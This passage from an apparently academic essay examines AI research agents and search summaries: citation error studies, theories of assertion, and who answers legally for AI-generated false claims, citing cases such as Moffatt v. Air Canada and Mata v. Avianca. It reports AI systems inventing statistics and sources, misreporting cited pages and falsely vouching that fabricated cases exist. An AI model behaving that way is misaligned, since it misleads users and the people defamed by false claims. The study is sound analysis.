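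Research agents also invent links more often than simpler systems do. Rao and colleagues found that 10.7% of the links from two deep research agents had apparently never existed, compared with 4.8% for eight models with ordinary web search. But the rate was 13.3% for Google's agent and 3.5% for OpenAI's, so long research doesn't have to produce many invented links.

The companies have since released newer models, but Zyskind's tests, described earlier, suggest that these still overstate what their sources contain.

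### Where the evidence gets lost

Hirsch and colleagues used 20 research questions to trace errors through three systems. They compared what each agent wrote with the material it had received, and sorted the errors into four types.

| Type of error | What goes wrong | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The agent's material doesn't support the claim | The report describes a crowd at the opening, which no note mentions |
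| Uncited input reliance | The claim depends on material that had no citation | A note gives 1934 without a source, and the report repeats it |
| Uncited output | The agent drops a citation | A note cites the archive for 1934, but the report gives no source |
| Insufficient citations | The agent keeps only some of the citations it needs | The report cites the archive but not the harbor log for the two-year gap |

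In AI-Q, the orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports, at the writing stage. The researcher agent made mistakes more often (in 70.8% of its sampled sentences, compared with 30.9% for the orchestrator), but many of them never reached the final reports.

About 70% of the orchestrator's errors concerned citations, and the rest were hallucinations. In one case, a note cited Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter for the company's plan to keep most of its major holdings. The orchestrator repeated the point accurately but left out the citation, so the user couldn't see what evidence the agent had used.

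TrajectoryKit, which uses a small open model for every role, made more troubling errors. All the errors in its final reports arose with the orchestrator, and 95% were hallucinations. The orchestrator often invented a precise statistic and cited a source for it that didn't contain it. Hirsch and colleagues think the strength of the model explains the difference better than the arrangement of the agents, but they didn't test this by swapping models.

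A language model judged all these errors, and its labels matched those of human reviewers for 76% of 50 sentences from AI-Q. The percentages are therefore approximate, and 20 questions are a small sample.

Hirsch and colleagues also tested two changes to AI-Q based on these findings. In one, they told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. In the other, they replaced the researcher agent's notes with snippets taken directly from the pages, so that the orchestrator read the source text instead of a summary. On 50 questions, each change raised the share of claims with adequate citations from about 65% to 70%. The standard errors were three to four points, so the true gain could be smaller.

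### Inquiry, imitation or an instrument of the user

The argument that search agents inquire starts from their behavior. A good agent turns a question into searches, reads the results, and can look for information it lacks. It could have a question on its research agenda without being conscious, if that means being in a state that directs searches toward an answer and responds to relevant information. This parallels defining basing for claims instead of beliefs. However, Friedman and Haack both describe inquirers as wanting to know, and someone who takes that literally can deny that any current agent inquires, however well it searches.

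On the opposing view, agents have learned to reproduce the form of a research report, and training rewards them for text that a user or a judging model will accept. Haack (1995) reports Peirce's warning that if sham reasoning becomes common, people will come to regard reasoning as "mainly decorative". An agent's plan and searches seem decorative in this sense if it then attaches an invented statistic to a real page. In a later essay, Haack adds that hard work without honesty can do more harm than good, because it makes the pretense more convincing. A report based on 150 tool calls looks more thorough than one based on two, even if its citations support fewer of its claims.

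The imitation view explains TrajectoryKit's invented statistics well, but it fits AI-Q less well because most of the errors in AI-Q's reports were citation problems rather than claims that went beyond its notes. Fake reasoning is also an imperfect comparison for an agent trained on correct answers, because the agent has no conclusion fixed in advance and its reward depends on the truth, at least for questions whose answers the developers know. The comparison is closer when a developer rewards reports for looking well researched.

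Some of the disagreement disappears if the inquiry belongs to the user. Suppose the detective asks the trash collector to bag everything at the scene. The collecting is part of the detective's inquiry even if the collector doesn't care who committed the crime. Similarly, a user who wants to know when the bridge opened is the one inquiring, and the agent is an instrument for answering the question. This fits Friedman's point in *The Interrogative Structure of Inquiry* that inquiring involves action as well as a state of mind, since sending out an agent is one of the user's actions. *Epistemic Agency in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) also describes the models as cognitive aids and objects to treating their fluent output as authoritative knowledge.

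The instrument view describes current agents best, because it doesn't require them to want anything and it allows for large differences in how well they search. Its weakness is that an agent, unlike a telescope or a thermometer, chooses which sources to open, whether to look for disagreement, and when to stop. In these respects it is more like a research assistant, who can also be inquiring while serving someone else's inquiry. The comparison would be fair for agents that reliably met all four marks, whatever one thinks about their minds.

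The user also depends on the agent's decisions, which the report may not reveal. If the agent stopped after the newspaper and the blog and the report doesn't say so, the user can't tell that it never looked for the council's records. A user who needs the right year should therefore look for sources that give a different one, or ask the agent to. Someone who reads "1931", believes it and stops wondering has settled the question in Friedman's sense, even though the year is wrong.

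## Whether the output is an assertion

A user who reads that the footbridge opened in 1931 and stops wondering when it opened has treated the sentence as an assertion, which is a speaker's claim that something is true. But a sentence can look like an assertion without being one. In an example from Williams and Bayne's *Chatting with Bots* (2024), someone who says "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone isn't claiming anything about Chad. The fourth premise of the argument for evidence-based assertion requires that someone put the claim forward as true and answer for it. If a model's output is like the microphone test, the model can't fill that role, however good its sources are.

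### Assertion as an act with its own rule

Many philosophers define assertion as the act to which a particular rule, or norm, applies. Williamson made prominent the rule that you should assert only what you know, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* describes a surge of interest in it. Rival rules require only that the claim be true, that you believe it, or that you have justification for believing it. Mandelkern and Dorst (2022), in *Assertion is Weak*, argue that assertion requires no more than belief, and that fairly low confidence is enough for belief.

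Someone who breaks the rule still makes an assertion. A liar is open to criticism because the rule applied to the lie. Under the resulting definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?*, a speaker asserts a claim if and only if the speaker is subject to the rule in making it.

The choice of rule affects when an evidence-based assertion is proper. If a historian states the wrong year because a well-kept register gives it, she follows a rule that requires justification but breaks one that requires knowledge. In the earlier example that weighed the archive against the model's memory, 1934 had a probability of 0.83. That might be enough for Mandelkern and Dorst, but a defender of the knowledge rule would probably want more before anyone stated the year without qualification.

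It is harder to explain what would make any such rule apply to a language model. Moving a piece of wood across a board is a chess move only if the rules of chess are in force. But Peter Pagin points out that assertion isn't much like a game in this respect. Chess players can look up the rules and rarely disagree about them, while philosophers can't agree on the rule for assertion. Herman Cappelen thinks our expectations of speakers vary so much between contexts that there is no single act of assertion to define.

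Perhaps a speaker has to understand the rule for assertion in order to assert anything. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) offers some evidence that models do understand it, at least implicitly. It examined which of four sentences models would allow a character called Robin to say in each of 12 situations. The models seemed to apply the rule that Robin may assert only what she believes, rather than the rule that she may assert only what her evidence justifies. However, applying a rule to a character doesn't make that rule govern the model's own sentences.

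### Assertion as a commitment

Charles Peirce compared asserting something to signing a contract, because the speaker becomes liable to penalties if the claim is false. Marsili (2024), in *The definition of assertion*, divides this commitment into two parts. Accountability means that others may criticize the speaker or trust them less if the claim turns out to be false. Discursive responsibility is a duty to defend the claim when someone challenges it, or else take it back. To assert something, a speaker has to take on both by explicitly presenting it as true.

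A good way to test this commitment is to ask "Is that true?" If I only guess that Luca kissed Mara last night, I can reply that I don't know, but if I state that he did, I can't dismiss the question so easily.

On the commitment account, an evidence-based assertion would be one that the speaker can defend with the evidence it rests on. The duty to defend a claim is less demanding, because the speaker can meet it with evidence found later. Someone who says "1931" from memory and looks up the newspaper article only after a challenge has still given a reason. A post-rationalized citation could meet the duty in the same way, so the account doesn't guarantee the second premise, that the system makes the claim because of the passages.

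Chatbots can do much of what a committed speaker has to do. Williams and Bayne point out that chatbots often defend and explain their claims, avoid blatant contradictions and withdraw claims that turn out to be unsupported. But a chatbot can defend a claim when asked without having a duty to do so.

### Butlin and Viebahn's argument

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that current models can't assert because nobody can sanction them. With some details from Williams and Bayne's summary, the argument runs as follows:

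1. A speaker can assert only if its outputs have a descriptive function and the agents it interacts with can sanction it.
2. A model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement, because its outputs function merely to be probable.
3. Further training for groundedness or correctness may give its outputs the function of being true or informative.
4. People can sanction a speaker only if they keep track of its credibility, it is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for it.
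5. Losing credibility isn't bad for current models.
6. Therefore, current models can't assert, even after the further training.

Butlin and Viebahn accept that people can keep track of how reliable a chatbot is. Some chatbots may also be sensitive to this, since human ratings shape their behavior during training. To show that this isn't enough for assertion, they imagine a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough presses of a button for reporting wrong readings. It responds to complaints, but it doesn't seem to make assertions or suffer a sanction. They think a system would probably have to be conscious, or care about something, before losing credibility could be bad for it.

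Someone could resist the fifth step by appealing to Weiner's *A credibility backed norm for testimony* (2020), which treats the loss of credibility as a sanction because it reduces the speaker's power to make people believe things. A chatbot can lose that power too, whether or not the loss matters to it. But so can a thermometer, so anyone who drops the requirement of interests needs another reason to deny that thermometers make assertions.

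Correcting a model also differs in practice from correcting a person. A historian corrected in public will usually remember the correction. If a user points out that the bridge opened in 1934, the model may generate an apology and a corrected answer, but its weights stay the same, so the next user may read 1931 again unless the developer acts on the complaint.

### What retrieval adds to the two requirements

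Retrieval helps most with the descriptive function, although it may give outputs the function of describing the wrong thing. Training for groundedness rewards a sentence for matching the retrieved passages, even if they are wrong. The outputs may therefore have the function of describing documents rather than bridges, as the relay view would predict. Training for correctness, which compares answers with known facts, is better evidence that the outputs have the function of describing the bridge. A defender of groundedness could reply that developers want grounded answers because the documents are usually right, so describing the documents is a means of describing the bridge.

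Retrieval does less to make a model subject to sanctions. Links make its credibility easier to track, because a user can open the archive entry and catch a misreport, but few users open links. Retrieved documents also don't give the model interests. They connect its output to people who have interests, such as the reporter, but readers can blame the reporter only for the article, not for what the model does with it.

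Retrieval makes a bigger difference to someone who already accepts that models make assertions. *The Polite Liar* (2025) gives the example of a model that says "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to a calendar. According to the paper, the model makes a real assertion and so presents itself as being in a position to know, which it isn't. A model that retrieves and uses the calendar entry doesn't have this fault.

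### Proto-assertion and make-believe

Williams and Bayne think assertion comes in degrees. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day is doing more than making a noise, but she isn't fully asserting that she went to the zoo. They call toddlers and chatbots proto-asserters, meaning they have some features of asserters, or have them only partly.

Williams and Bayne cite an experiment by Marks and Tegmark on two Llama models as evidence that models have something like beliefs. Marks and Tegmark found patterns of internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true. Altering the activity along these patterns made the models treat false statements as true and true statements as false. Williams and Bayne don't count a self-calibrating thermometer as making assertions, because it can't explain its readings or switch between stating, asking and pretending.

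Calling a chatbot a proto-asserter describes well what it can do, but doesn't settle the fourth premise. When a toddler gets something wrong, an adult is usually there to correct it. The term "proto-asserter" leaves open whether anyone does this for a chatbot's claims.

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, holds that the outputs are literally meaningless but meaningful within a game of make-believe. Users imagine that the chatbot is a speaker, much as children imagine that a doll is a baby. Users can still learn facts this way. If someone tells you that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, you learn where it is by imagining Italy as a boot. Similarly, a user could learn when the footbridge opened by imagining that a model is telling them about it.

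Williams and Bayne object that Mallory's account makes a chatbot merely a more convincing prop than a calculator, when it seems closer to a real speaker. Retrieval doesn't refute the account, but it limits how much of the exchange is pretense. The clerk really recorded 1934, and a user who opens the entry doesn't have to imagine a speaker.

### Respect and meaning

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, reaches the same conclusion as Butlin and Viebahn by considering what people owe one another in conversation. Assertion, in Almotahari's technical sense, requires the ability to pass on knowledge as successful human assertions do. Only cooperative speakers have this ability, and they have "discursive respect", a disposition to take the other person's goal in the conversation properly into account and act accordingly.

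Almotahari then argues that models lack discursive respect for us because we don't owe it to them. A person who receives such respect within a joint activity has to return it, or they take advantage of whoever gave it. I owe you an explanation if I walk away while you are in the middle of a sentence, but I owe a chatbot nothing if I close the browser tab while it is answering.

A critic could accept that closing the tab wrongs nobody and still reject the conclusion. A search agent that looks for the council register because the user wants the true year seems to take that goal into account. Almotahari replies that a state counts as respect, or as something equivalent, only if it can obligate the other party. This makes the argument hard to answer, but it also makes it depend more on moral status than on how well the agent serves the user. Almotahari allows that models may pass on knowledge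 by reliable signaling, as some animals do.

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) deny that the outputs have literal meaning. If Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, her intention determines whether she means the animal or the sports equipment. They argue that intentions determine meaning in this way for language in general, and that models lack the right kind of intentions. If they are right, "The bridge opened in 1934" isn't an assertion when a model produces it, because it has no content to assert.

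By contrast, *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) holds that ordinary linguistic conventions are enough to give a chatbot's outputs meaning, even if the chatbot has no intentions and doesn't mean what it says. This makes it easier to explain what is wrong with "1931", because a sentence must be meaningful to be false. But it leaves open whether the model asserts anything. Poibeau, in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, likewise argues that a model's words may refer to things in the world while its claims are still false or unstable, and turns from reference to assertion and commitment.

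We may not have to choose a single theory of assertion. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), Cappelen and Dever suggest making the notion of assertion less human-centered so that it can fit machines. Williams and Bayne reply that Cappelen and Dever haven't worked out such a theory or shown that it would be better. In *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, Marsili proposes to keep several conceptions of assertion and accept that a model's outputs satisfy them to different degrees. This explains why people's intuitions conflict, but the commitment account is still the most directly relevant to the fourth premise, which requires someone to answer for the claim.

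### Three sentences about the footbridge

A model could report the year as a flat claim, as the same claim with a link, or as a claim about the archive. The table shows the commitments a human author would take on with each.

| Sentence | What the author claims | Answer to "Is that true?" | If the clerk got the year wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The bridge opened in 1934." | A fact about the bridge | The author has to find a reason | The author has to take it back |
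| The same sentence, with a link to the archive entry | The same fact | The author can point to the entry | The author has to take it back, but has an excuse |
| "According to the council archive, the bridge opened in 1934." | A fact about the archive | "That is the year in the entry" | The author has nothing to take back |

Under a knowledge norm, asserting either of the first two sentences requires knowing when the bridge opened, while asserting the third requires knowing only what the archive contains.

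On Marsili's commitment account, a challenged speaker can give reasons or defer to the person whose testimony they relied on. A link gives a reason before anyone asks for one. It doesn't transfer the writer's commitment to the clerk, because the writer still has to withdraw the linked sentence if the clerk was wrong. If the writer instead says "according to the council archive", the clerk is responsible for the year, and the writer is responsible only for reporting the entry correctly. Even so, a writer who answers a question about the bridge this way suggests that the archive is worth trusting, and would mislead readers by hiding a known problem with it.

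Butlin and Viebahn's objection applies to all three sentences if a model produces them, because it concerns the speaker and not the wording. The linked sentence then includes a reason for a claim the model isn't committed to. The clerk is committed only to what the entry contains, so a reader can't always treat the clerk as committed to the claim instead. If the clerk wrote "probably 1934" and the model dropped "probably", the clerk didn't vouch for the unqualified claim. The same is true of any claim that the cited page doesn't support.

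The third sentence is a special case for Hattiangadi and Schoubye. Suppose Sita overhears the remark about the bat without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant. She can still report that someone said a bat is stuck in the window, and "bat" then means whatever the original speaker meant. Similarly, a person who quotes the archive could use "opened" in the clerk's sense, whether the clerk meant the ceremony or the first day of public use. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that deferring to other speakers can replace the intentions a model lacks, so on their view even the third sentence would be meaningless if a model produced it.

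For Williams and Bayne, a model's choice among the three sentences could be evidence of how close it comes to assertion. A researcher could vary the source's quality and record whether the model states the archive's year as fact but attributes the newspaper's year to the newspaper. A model that did this consistently would be adjusting, at least in form, what it puts forward as true.

### Support without an assertion

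A claim can be well supported even if nobody asserts it. Suppose a search agent infers the two-year gap between the ferry and the bridge from the archive entry and the harbor log, and writes a sentence stating the gap in a file. The records make the gap probable, and the agent wrote the sentence because of them. Neither fact depends on anyone taking responsibility for the sentence. Almotahari, Mallory, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye all deny that models assert, but they allow that people can gain knowledge from what models produce.

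However, the user loses someone who has to answer for the claim. If a historian asserts that there was a gap, she has to defend or withdraw the claim when someone produces a record of another ferry. People who repeat her claim can refer doubters to her. Lackey's teacher, Stella, can answer for her lesson in this way even though she doesn't believe it. If only the agent's file contains the claim, a doubter can consult the two records, but nobody has a duty to explain or correct the inference, and nobody vouches for the claim until someone repeats it as true.

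This matters little to someone idly curious about a footbridge, but more if the council engraves 1934 on a plaque. The council is then asserting the year and should have someone check the register first.

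## Who is responsible for a claim made from cited sources

Suppose the council engraves the wrong year on its plaque because a model gave that year and cited a page for it. Somebody wrote the page, a search provider found it, a developer trained the model that summarized it, and another firm may have built the product the council used. The council then repeated the claim. With AI Overviews, Google is the search provider, the developer and the product's provider.

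We have to ask which of these parties must give reasons for the claim, which is to blame if it is false, and which is legally liable for any harm. The answers can differ. The archive may have the best reasons for its year, the council may be to blame for not looking at the register, and perhaps neither owes anyone money, since a wrong date on a plaque does little damage. Conversely, a court can order a company to stop doing something even if no employee was careless.

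### Referring a challenge back

If a historian tells you that the footbridge opened in 1934 and you repeat it, you can refer anyone who doubts it to the historian. In the 1980s, Robert Brandom gave an account of assertion in which people who assert something also license others to repeat it and to refer challenges back to them.

Suppose a model tells you a year and cites an entry that a clerk made in an archive's register. Someone who doubts the year could question the model, but it may have no duty to defend its claims, so it seems better to send them to the entry. But they might be asking either whether the clerk recorded the right year or whether the entry gives that year at all. The clerk, or the archive that keeps the register, can answer only for the year in the entry. A historian who passes on the clerk's date is responsible for having read the entry correctly. When a model passes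 it on, that responsibility falls on the firm behind the model, or else the user has to check the entry.

Whether a citation gives the user somewhere to send a challenge therefore depends on what went wrong.

| Failure | Invented example | Can the source's author answer the challenge? |
|---|---|---|
| The source is wrong | The newspaper gives 1931, and the model repeats it | Yes, the reporter has to defend or correct the year |
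| The model misreports the source | The archive gives 1934, and the model writes 1943 | No, the clerk never gave that year |
| The model combines accurate sources into a false claim | The model infers from the harbor log and the archive that nobody could cross for two years, but a second boat was running | No, the harbor master and the clerk were both right |

A bad combination is the hardest of these for a reader to catch, because every linked page is accurate and the mistake is in the inference. Blame is also less clear than the table might suggest. If the newspaper was wrong, the reporter may have been careless, but the firm may share the blame if its search favors newspapers over official records. In all three cases, a user who repeats the claim without checking may be partly to blame, depending on how much harm a mistake could do.

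### Whether the firm speaks through the model

On the proxy view, a chatbot's statements belong to the people or companies behind it. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, attributes versions of this view to several philosophers. Green and Michel hold that text-generating systems perform speech acts on behalf of the engineers who designed them. Philip Nickel places ultimate responsibility with persons or companies, "or with nobody at all", which allows for a responsibility gap.

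Löhr accepts the proxy view for simple transactions. If you order chocolate through Amazon's Alexa and receive socks, Amazon, not Alexa, owes you an apology. But Löhr thinks the view fails for more sophisticated chatbots. He imagines a future Alexa that learns from its owner and comes with a warning that it will need about a year to adapt. If it tells you that the sun is shining and it isn't, Amazon can reply that you bought a system that learns by making mistakes. No engineer controlled or could have predicted that sentence. Amazon would be responsible for a defective product, for example if the errors continued long after the device should have learned, but a single false statement doesn't make the product defective.

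But someone who makes a statement has a duty to the hearer to say something true and to have a good reason for it. Löhr calls this duty "directed" because the speaker owes it to particular people, not to society at large. If Amazon doesn't have this duty and the chatbot can't have it, nobody does. Löhr calls this a speech act responsibility gap.

Critics of the idea of responsibility gaps, such as Daniel Tigard, say that some supposed examples are just accidents, for which we shouldn't expect to hold anyone responsible. Löhr replies that we can't treat a chatbot's false statement this way, because a statement hardly makes sense without somebody committed to its truth. We must therefore either extend the notion of responsibility to chatbots, which Löhr prefers, or admit that we have no words for what they do.

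The argument is weaker for search products than for the imagined Alexa, which needs a year to get to know its user. Google presents an Overview as an answer to a question, not as a first attempt. It also can't claim that errors are unforeseeable. The error rate in the audit of AI Overviews gives it reason to expect that the cited pages won't support some claims, even if it can't predict which ones. A newspaper publisher is likewise responsible for its reporters' mistakes, even though it can't predict each one.

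Holding the chatbot responsible wouldn't help the user much if Butlin and Viebahn are right that losing credibility isn't bad for it. We may already have terms for what chatbots do, since philosophers have proposed "proto-assertion" and make-believe.

But Löhr is right that the proxy view leaves something out. Usually nobody at the firm has read the sentence, so nobody there can tell this user why the model wrote 1931, and the firm may never learn that it did. Once the user complains, however, an employee can compare the sentence with the cited page and either defend or withdraw it. The firm can therefore supply much of what is missing for cited claims by answering complaints.

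A Canadian tribunal dealt with a similar dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who had to travel after a grandmother's death, that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after buying a ticket. The answer linked to a page on the airline's website that said the airline didn't give the discount after travel. When Moffatt asked for the discount, the airline refused.

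Air Canada suggested the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether on a static page or from a chatbot. The link didn't help the airline, because Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the website was more reliable than another. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$800. The decision came from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts, but it fits the proxy view well.

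### Defamation and content from others

Liability is most at issue when a false statement damages someone's reputation. In the United States and other countries with English legal traditions, a person who repeats a defamatory statement is generally as liable as if they had made it first, even if they name the source. Suppose a newspaper falsely reports that the footbridge's builder stole public money, and a blogger writes, "According to the newspaper, the builder stole public money." The blogger has described the newspaper's report accurately, but a court will consider whether the builder stole the money. Exceptions include fair reports of court proceedings. Booksellers and libraries, which pass on text without adopting it, are generally liable only if they knew or should have known that it was defamatory.

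Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, gives online services much broader protection. Courts may not treat them as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* quotes a 2025 ruling in *Stearns v. Google* that the law generally protects search engines from claims over how they moderate content created by others. In *Doe v. Snap*, a Delaware court applied the law to material that another user had created entirely, a case Goldman discusses in *Section 230 Preempts Predator Access Claims Against Apple, Snap, and Verizon*.

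A generated summary doesn't fit this rule neatly. Under the statute, anyone who is even partly responsible for creating or developing information counts as a provider of it. In a 2008 case about the website Roommates.com, a federal appeals court held that a service helps develop content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful.

If an Overview copies the false accusation against the builder word for word, the accusation still comes from the newspaper, and Google would have a good argument for protection under Section 230. A faithful paraphrase is harder to classify, because the model produced the wording but not the accusation. If the model misreports its sources or combines them into a new accusation, no other person has provided that accusation, so Section 230 shouldn't apply. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a recorded discussion with the law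 professor Eugene Volokh, takes the broader position that the law doesn't protect AI-generated content.

If courts protect faithful summaries but not unfaithful ones, citing a source would reduce a firm's liability only when the source contains the claim. A firm would then be safer accurately repeating a junk website than slightly misreporting a careful newspaper. This would give developers a legal reason to aim for attributability.

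### Lawsuits in the United States

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025 over claims that the cited sources allegedly did not support. The government had never sued the company, but according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, former customers said they had backed out after Google searches led them to believe Wolf River had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices.

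The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, Google cited numerous sources for its claims, none of which contained the information. One customer canceled a $150,000 contract even though the business's chief executive had explained that the claims were false. If the allegations are true, whoever wrote the cited pages is not responsible for the claims, and the links only made them look better supported.

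In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts because Google had waited too long to move it to federal court. The ruling didn't address whether Google is liable. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, the case is considerably stronger than some earlier ones, since Wolf River appears not to be a public figure and appears to have evidence of lost business.

Under US constitutional law, public figures must also prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If the defendant is a company, they must prove this about the people there who were responsible for the publication. This is difficult when a model generates the statement and nobody at the company reads it first.

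The radio host Mark Walters lost a defamation case against OpenAI in Georgia in May 2025, after ChatGPT falsely linked him to embezzlement. Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, writes that the court relied partly on OpenAI's warnings to users that the output could be wrong. Walters argued that OpenAI knew its model could hallucinate, but he presented no evidence that anyone there could have known this particular output would probably be false.

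Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, has gotten further against Google. His complaint lists 22 statements from August to October 2025, including invented criminal convictions and accusations of sexual assault, and alleges that Google's AI also fabricated its sources. On July 24, 2026, Judge Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case. Google had argued that Starbuck failed to show damages, a third party who received the statements, or actual malice. Google assumed for its motion that an AI output can be defamatory, so the ruling doesn't settle whether it can, or whether Section 230 applies.

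The ruling lets the case proceed without finding Google liable, because at this stage Delaware courts ask only whether a plaintiff could possibly succeed. For now, the judge accepted an allegation that Google's AI had "admitted" giving false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck was relying on the same system that allegedly kept making false statements. The reliability of that output as evidence and the effect of Google's disclaimers are questions for later in the case.

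The most important difference between *Starbuck* and *Walters* is the earlier warnings. Starbuck says Google's legal department received written complaints in July and August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. If Starbuck can prove that the responsible employees knew about the false claims and did nothing, Google could no longer blame an unpredictable model. A journalist who invents a source must know it, but a model's invented citation doesn't show what anyone at Google knew, so it is weaker evidence of actual malice than the warnings.

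### Two German rulings

German courts have more directly considered whether an AI summary is the search company's own statement. LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ruled against Google on May 28 in a case brought by two related publishing companies. Someone had searched for the name of the publishers' online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The Overview began with "yes" and stated that the publisher was known for dubious business practices. It also falsely linked the publisher to other firms and advised readers on how to protect themselves.

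The first source the model cited was a law firm's warning about a different business. The warning didn't mention the publishers, and no linked page connected them to that business. The model had apparently merged information about separate companies, so nobody who wrote those pages had made the accusation.

Google argued that readers could see from the links that the information came from other websites, and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court gave several reasons for treating the Overview as Google's own statement anyway:

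- It answered the question in its own words and with its own structure, and included claims that none of the pages contained.
- Google could compare the summary with the cited pages, even if it couldn't check whether the pages themselves were right.
- The publishers couldn't have sued the cited websites, because those websites had never made the claims.

The court held that whoever makes a statement isn't freed from liability just because readers can check it. It compared Overviews to newspaper headlines, which German courts can judge separately from the article if the headlines make sense on their own. It added that Overviews would be much less useful if readers had to check every link.

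The court didn't need to decide whether Google's duty to check began only when somebody complained, because the publishers had complained in February and Google still hadn't compared the text with its sources. It issued a preliminary injunction that forbids most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

The type of liability in this case doesn't require fault, so the court didn't have to find that anyone at Google was to blame. It also didn't have to find that anyone believed the accusation. The court gave Google's freedom of expression less weight because the opinion came from an algorithm and didn't express anyone's conviction. German law can thus hold a firm liable for a statement even if the model that generated it asserts nothing.

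The injunction also covers some claims that resemble complaints in customers' online reviews. Google offered the reviews as support, but the court said they didn't establish that the complaints were true. If this reasoning holds, a firm that states other people's accusations as fact may also be liable for errors in its sources. Connor reported for the German broadcaster DW that Google intended to appeal and that the ruling was not yet final.

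Four days later, a Berlin court, LG Berlin II (2026), reached a different result in a case about AI-generated search content on imitation perfumes. A cosmetics group claimed that a search company had infringed its trademarks and competed unfairly. According to *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Grünecker, the court rejected these claims because users understand such texts as summaries of other websites, and the company provides only the technical framework. This reasoning is close to the relay view. Grünecker thinks the Berlin ruling better reflects how AI search works than the Munich ruling does.

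The rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Berlin court had to decide whether the text was the company's own commercial communication, not whether the company was liable for a false accusation. Its description of AI search fits only summaries that match the pages they cite. If an Overview contains an accusation that appears on none of those pages, users who mistake the Overview for a summary of other websites will find the accusation more convincing.

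Grünecker suggests that the duty to investigate complaints may matter more to search companies than the question of whose statement a summary is. If other courts follow the Munich court on this point, companies will have to compare a disputed summary with its sources even when the violation isn't obvious. Citations would make that comparison easier, so a company would have less excuse for not making it.

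### Professionals who repeat a model's claims

A professional who publishes a model's claims takes responsibility for them, whatever the model does. In June, Hale (2026) reported on AI hallucinations in a report by KPMG, one of the world's largest accounting and consulting firms, in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...AI hallucinations*. In the same article, GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-generated text, warned that invented citations are becoming more common.

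Löhr's gap doesn't arise here, because KPMG published the report under its own name. A reader who doubts a claim in it can ask KPMG for reasons. The firm can point to a cited work only if that work exists and supports the claim. It can't reasonably point to the model, since readers rely on a consulting firm partly because they expect its staff to have checked its claims. Liability is narrower, because a client who paid for such a report might demand the money back, but someone who only read it would usually have no contract with the firm.

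Citing references also gives a professional more to answer for. A reference in a report suggests that somebody consulted the work, so an invented one misleads readers about the research behind the report as well as its subject.

Courts apply this standard strictly to lawyers. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers submitted a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had answered that they were and that they appeared in legal databases. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they stood by the cases after the other side couldn't find them. The judge saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. The lawyers could have met that duty by looking up the decisions, just as the council could meet its own by checking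 the register before it orders the plaque.
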